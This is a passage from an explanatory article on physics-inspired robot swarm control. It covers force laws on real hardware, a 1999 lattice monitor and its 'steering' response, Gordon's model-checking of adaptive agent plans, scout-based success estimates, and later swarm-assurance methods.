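The force law must also change to handle sensor noise. A robot cannot make arbitrarily small changes in speed, so very weak forces have no effect on it. This leaves a narrow zone around the desired spacing where the robot can rest without disturbing its neighbours. Apker and Potter calculate the zone's width by dividing the smallest force that affects the robot by the steepness of the force law at the desired spacing, and they choose a law whose zone is wide enough for the expected noise. The Spearses' original law has no such zone, because its force reverses abruptly at the desired spacing.

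For aircraft that cannot stop, Apker and Potter return to the gas model. Each aircraft keeps a constant speed, and the controller changes only its heading, using a virtual twisting force. A weak twist makes the aircraft follow one another in a spiral over the target, while a strong one scatters them so that they cover the area more evenly. The aircraft can carry out every command the controller gives, but they no longer form a precise lattice.

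Wiegand and Ellis call the underlying problem the "prediction versus control dilemma" in their chapter of the book by Spears and Spears. They discuss modelling natural phenomena alongside control input, and ways of testing agents whose motion is constrained. The term fits what happened with the lattices. A physicist can change a force law that describes motion wrongly, but in a robot the law sets the intended motion, which the wheels or wings may not be able to produce. Each correction for the vehicle makes the controller more practical but less like the simple system that the Spearses could analyse by hand.

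### Predictions on real robots

In the 2004 trials, seven slow wheeled robots held a small lattice. A different group, made up of computer scientists at three American universities, later found a closer match between a physics-style prediction and a real swarm. As Werner (2021) describes in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, they designed an algorithm for abstract particles that move on a grid and tend to stay near one another. Their theory predicted that the particles would stay scattered until this tendency passed a threshold, then gather abruptly.

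Physicists at Georgia Tech tested the prediction with 30 robots. Each was a plastic puck 4 centimetres across, with loose magnetic beads inside and small bristles for feet. A vibrating motor made it wander in irregular circles on a platform a little over a metre long. The team strengthened the magnets over a series of experiments. The robots stayed spread out until the magnets passed a certain strength, then quickly formed clumps.

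This is the kind of warning the Spearses lacked when their clusters broke up in 1999. The experiment also avoids the problem with vehicles, because real magnets pull the pucks together. The pucks calculate no forces and follow no way points, so there is no gap between the movement a controller commands and the movement a robot makes. But the designer gives up most of her control, and cannot send the pucks down a corridor or towards a leak by changing a line of code.

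Programmable robots usually perform worse on hardware than in simulation. *Spatial coverage without computation* describes a very simple controller, not based on physics, that covered 71–76% of a test area in simulation but did moderately worse in 20 trials with 25 real robots.

Some of the newest controllers, such as the neural-network system by Jin and colleagues, adjust the forces as the swarm moves, which should help it adapt to surroundings that its designers did not foresee. This makes hand calculation even harder, because the Spearses' formulas assume that the designer fixes the settings in advance, including a single value for G.

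## From predictable swarms to assured behaviour

The laws for lattices and gases describe how a swarm behaves on average. Anyone who must approve a swarm of aircraft for use near people will also want to know whether any single aircraft could do something dangerous, and what happens if conditions change after launch.

Behavioural assurance is evidence that a system will stay within set bounds. A designer can predict what the system will typically do, but a prediction that is right on average can be wrong about a case that matters. She can prove that a property, meaning a precise statement of what the system must always or never do, holds in every state the system can reach, but the proof can be valid for a model that differs from the real machine. She can also monitor the system as it runs and step in when something goes wrong, but a monitor can miss a fault that nobody designed it to detect.

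Most work in physicomimetics is about predicting how swarms will behave. Spears, Kerr and Spears call a swarm "safe" if it is predictable and controllable "in the aggregate". This is weaker than the everyday meaning of the word. A swarm that predictably lost one robot in ten to collisions would count as safe if the designer could change that rate by adjusting a setting.

A few guarantees cover every agent. For example, the controller limits each agent's speed and the force between any two agents, whatever the rest of the swarm is doing. Mathematicians can also prove that some swarms will settle, by finding a quantity such as energy that can only decrease. Spears, Kerr and Spears cite other groups' work of this kind but rely on averages themselves.

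### Monitoring a lattice

The Spearses tried monitoring in the same year they introduced artificial physics. *Distributed Spatial Control and Global Monitoring of Mobile Agents* (Gordon, Spears and colleagues, 1999) combined the method with a system for checking programs as they run. The Spearses' two co-authors, Oleg Sokolsky and Insup Lee of the University of Pennsylvania, had helped to develop that system.

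The group added a monitor because a swarm can fill holes in its formation on its own but cannot restore a distorted outline. The micro-air vehicles it had in mind would weigh 50 to 70 grams, light enough for a gust to bend the whole formation. Corrupted software or widespread mechanical failure could also distort it.

In a finished hexagonal lattice, an agent's neighbours are either at almost the same point as the agent or about R away. Each agent therefore sends an alert when it finds a neighbour between 0.25R and 0.75R away, or between 1.25R and 1.5R away. When R is 50 units, these ranges are 12.5 to 37.5 units and 62.5 to 75 units.

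An observer, perhaps the plane that dropped the vehicles, counts the alerts. It doesn't have to see the formation. It averages the count over three time intervals and raises an alarm if the new average is more than 1.15 times the previous one plus 100. If the previous average was 1,000, for example, the alarm goes off above 1,250. The group chose this threshold by experiment.

They tested the system on 150 simulated vehicles. As the lattice formed, the alerts declined and no alarm went off. They then simulated a blast on one side that exerted a force of 100·G/r² on a vehicle at distance r. With G at 1,200, the force on a vehicle 100 units away would be 12, whereas the standard settings limit the force between two agents to 1. The alerts rose sharply and triggered the alarm.

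The observer responded by telling every vehicle to suspend repulsion for three intervals. The vehicles drew together, then spread out again when repulsion resumed. Gordon and colleagues called this "steering". They did not explain why it works, but it probably works because it partly recreates the tight clump from which the lattice first formed, and the potential energy that helps a swarm form a good lattice.

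To score the result, they found the largest perfect hexagon in the formation and counted the lattice points along one side. After the blast this side was on average 1.8 points shorter than in the original formation, and after steering it was only 0.6 points shorter. For scale, a hexagon with five points on a side contains 61 points, and one with three contains 19. The averages come from ten experiments, and the difference was statistically significant. They compared the same swarms before and after steering and had no control group left unsteered for the same length of time, although Gordon and colleagues reported that without steering the dent usually stayed.

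The observer could not tell from the monitor's alerts whether steering had worked, since their pattern was much the same with or without it. After a blast, the number of alerts fell again even when nobody steered the swarm, because the agents soon had neighbours at the right distances, although the formation's outline was still dented. To measure the improvement, the group needed a view of the whole formation, which they had assumed the observer would not have.

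Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that the property they monitored does not guarantee a hexagonal lattice. Under its definition, the 150 vehicles would send no alerts even if they all collapsed into one point or scattered until none could sense another. The alarm also responds only to an increase, so a swarm that formed badly and stayed that way would not set it off.

They also conceded that the observer was the main disadvantage compared with a fully decentralized swarm. They thought it unavoidable because they believed a formation cannot recover from severe damage unless information is gathered somewhere, a view the experiment doesn't test. The experiment does show that one short broadcast can fix a problem that the local forces leave unsolved, though the swarm then depends on a single observer and on every vehicle's radio.

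### Proving that an agent still obeys its rules

Diana Gordon was also working on proving how agents would behave. Her paper *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not harm a human. A computer cannot check a law this general, so a designer has to turn it into specific properties, such as "never delete a user's file". Gordon asked how an agent can learn from experience and still keep to such rules.

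Each of her agents follows a plan written as a finite-state machine, which lists the agent's possible states, the actions it may take in each, and the conditions for moving to another. In her main example, one rover on a distant planet collects samples, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. One property required of their plans is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. Another is that whenever the first rover delivers something, the lander eventually receives something.

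A model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a model, confirmed that the three plans together satisfy both properties. The plans have only 12 combined states, but Gordon doubted that most readers could work out the answer from the diagrams.

Once the agents are at work they start to learn, and any change to a plan could break a property. Checking everything again after each change would be slow, but Gordon proved that some changes need no new check. If a change only removes actions or narrows the conditions for a move, the new plan allows only sequences of actions that were already possible under the old one. If none of those sequences broke a property, the new plan cannot break one either. So if the lander's transmitter fails, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan at once.

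Adding an action gives no such guarantee. Redirecting one can preserve some properties and break others. If an agent working from a single plan stays where it is when it would previously have moved on, it cannot do anything newly forbidden, so every "never" property still holds. But it might now wait forever, which would break an "eventually" property. When several agents have separate plans, even the "never" guarantee is lost, because changing one plan can let the group reach combinations of states it could not reach before.

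For the risky changes, Gordon wrote faster checks that look only at what the change could affect. In tests with three agents of 45 states each, the fastest took about 6 millionths of a second, while a full check averaged 48 minutes. She reported this as a half-billion-fold speedup. That number is inflated because the full check found over 12,000 errors per run on average and did an extra search for each. In another of her experiments, where the changes caused no errors, a full check of plans the same size took 0.77 seconds. The fast check would still be about 100,000 times faster than that.

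The fast check never approves an unsafe change, but it rejects many safe ones. For the 45-state plans, half of its verdicts were false alarms. Gordon argued that this matters little when an agent can try many other changes in the time one full check would take.

Her method does not cover plans that involve chance. It also does not cover deadlines, so it can check that something eventually happens but not that it happens within a set time. She also noted that a learner must check that its plan is still useful, because a plan that allows no actions satisfies every rule.

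### Yes-or-no answers and approximate laws

When a model checker confirms a property, that property holds in every possible run of the model, including very unlikely ones. The law for G_t, the force strength at which clusters break up, is approximate and describes only the clusters' average size, so it cannot guarantee that two aircraft will never touch.

On the other hand, the law for G_t does not include the number of agents, while model checking depends heavily on that number. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 combined states, and each further agent multiplies the total by 45. With 73 agents the total passes 10¹²⁰, the size of one of the largest systems that had been model-checked when Gordon was writing. Physicomimetic agents also have positions and velocities, which a designer would have to round to a finite set of values before a model checker could search them.

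The two lines of work share an author, whose papers relate them differently. In 2000, Gordon treated artificial physics and formal checking as complementary. She described artificial physics as a way to keep agents within physical bounds, and wrote that it also needs rechecking and steering in severe, unexpected conditions. Later, Spears, Kerr and Spears presented physics as an alternative to formal checking. They cited *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* as an example of the traditional approach, which builds safety into individual agents. They argued that this is often too hard to compute for a swarm, and proposed building safety into the collective instead.

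The 1999 papers give reasons for Gordon's turn to physics such as the limited hardware of very small aircraft. She may also have turned to it because model checking could not cope with swarms, but this is only an inference. Her editorial work suggests that she saw physics and model checking as parts of one subject. Gordon-Spears and Spears published their analysis of the phase transition in a volume on formal approaches to agent-based systems that she co-edited. She was also one of the five editors of *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective* (Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, 2006), which includes a chapter called "Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents".

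The 2000 account, which describes a partnership, is more convincing because a law about average behaviour can't replace a rule that must hold without exception. In the 1999 experiment, a swarm had already entered a state that its forces could not correct.

### Sending scouts

An operator may only need to know whether enough of the swarm will get through a particular field of obstacles. In *Using scouts to predict swarm success rate*, Rebguns, Anderson-Sprecher and colleagues (2008), including both Spearses, proposed sending a few agents ahead to find out. Rebguns, Spears and colleagues (2010) developed the idea in *A Theoretical Framework for Estimating Swarm Success Probability Using Scouts*. Someone at the goal counts the scouts that arrive, and a formula converts the fraction that arrived into the probability that a desired share of the whole swarm will arrive. The operator can then call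 off the mission or send more agents to make up for expected losses.

Spears, Anderson-Sprecher and colleagues (2011), in *A Statistical Framework for Estimating the Success Rate of Liquid-Mimetic Swarms*, applied two formulas to simulated agents crossing a field of obstacles. One is the standard formula for repeated independent trials. If each agent has the same probability p of arriving, the probability that at least m out of N arrive is

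P = Σ C(N, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(N−j), summed over j from m to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents from N. The other is a new formula based on Bayes' theorem, which combines the scouts' results with a prior estimate of the chances.

A made-up case shows why the choice matters. Suppose 8 of 10 scouts arrive, and the operator wants at least 75 of 100 agents to get through. If she takes p to be exactly 0.8, the standard formula gives a 91% chance of success. But ten scouts are a small sample, and the true p could easily be 0.7 or 0.9. A simple Bayesian calculation that allows for this uncertainty, and starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, gives only about 56%.

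The standard formula also assumes that agents succeed or fail independently. But agents in a liquid-like swarm attract and repel one another, so a large group might jam in a gap that a few scouts got through. And the scouts cannot detect a hazard that appears after they have passed.

Artificial forces still control the agents, but the prediction of how well they will perform now comes from statistics rather than from the force law. In principle, the same approach would work with a controller that used no physics, which weakens the argument that a swarm must run on physical laws to be predictable.

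### Swarms that change their own settings

Suranga Hettiarachchi, one of the Spearses' doctoral students, worked on swarms that learn. His chapter in the Spearses' book covers robots that move around obstacles under the Lennard-Jones force. The robots learn offline before deployment, then keep learning online in unfamiliar surroundings. He called the online method DAEDALUS, short for "distributed agent evolution with dynamic adaptation to local unexpected scenarios".

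This kind of learning brings back the problem Gordon studied, because an analysis made before launch may no longer apply once the settings change. If each agent adjusts its own force strength, two neighbours may no longer exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The whole swarm can then start to drift without any outside push, and the usual potential energy calculations stop working.

Gordon's safe changes have no obvious equivalent here. Removing something from a finite-state plan never breaks a property, but in a swarm with the Spearses' original force law and standard settings, removing just a little force by lowering G from 750 to 650 breaks up the clusters.

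Her routine of rechecking after every change would carry over more easily. If all the agents adopted new settings together, a robot could recalculate G_t almost instantly and refuse any change that took G below G_t. Hettiarachchi's swarms would need a different formula because they use another force law. The recheck would protect only against the failure the formula describes.

### Swarm assurance since then

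Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025), who developed *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, say that real-world deployments of swarms remain rare because swarm behaviour is still hard to predict.

Safety research has since broadened beyond the Spearses' search for laws. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* notes that researchers had studied faults, security and how people interact with swarms, but had done little to assess swarm safety systematically. It proposes ten questions a designer should be able to answer. *AERoS* (2023) sets out a fuller process for assuring emergent behaviour, based on existing guidance for machine learning in autonomous systems, and applies it to a robot swarm that runs a public cloakroom.

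A process like this organises the evidence that a swarm is safe enough for a particular job. It doesn't predict anything itself, but a formula like the one for G_t could be part of that evidence. The cloakroom is a useful test because the robots work around members of the public, whereas the Spearses' lattices and corridors contained only robots and obstacles.

Model checking has also improved. Newer methods can treat agents as interchangeable and count how many are in each state instead of tracking each one separately. This allows a single check to cover swarms of any size, which weakens the claim that formal methods cannot handle swarms. But the general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case, so these tools sometimes return no answer.

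Other researchers train the controller to be safe. The Tech Briefs article *A Training Method for Multiagent Systems Promises Safe Operation* describes how engineers simulate many agents, record their collisions and other safety violations, and update the controller to reduce them. Each agent then continually calculates a safety zone based on the agents it can sense, and stays inside it. This method directly addresses collisions between individual agents, which the Spearses left to lower-level software. However, few violations in training do not prove that there will be none in situations the simulations left out.

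Work on the physics-based approach also continues. *FISC* (2026) treats about 1,000 simulated quadcopters as a compressible fluid. It defines four quantities, calculated from the states of the individual aircraft, that correspond to the basic variables of fluid dynamics, and it measures how far the swarm's flow departs from the solutions for a real fluid. Kerr and the Spearses made the same comparison with their gas, on a smaller scale and with a less realistic vehicle. This comparison tests the flow as a whole, so an operator would still need separate evidence that no two quadcopters will collide.
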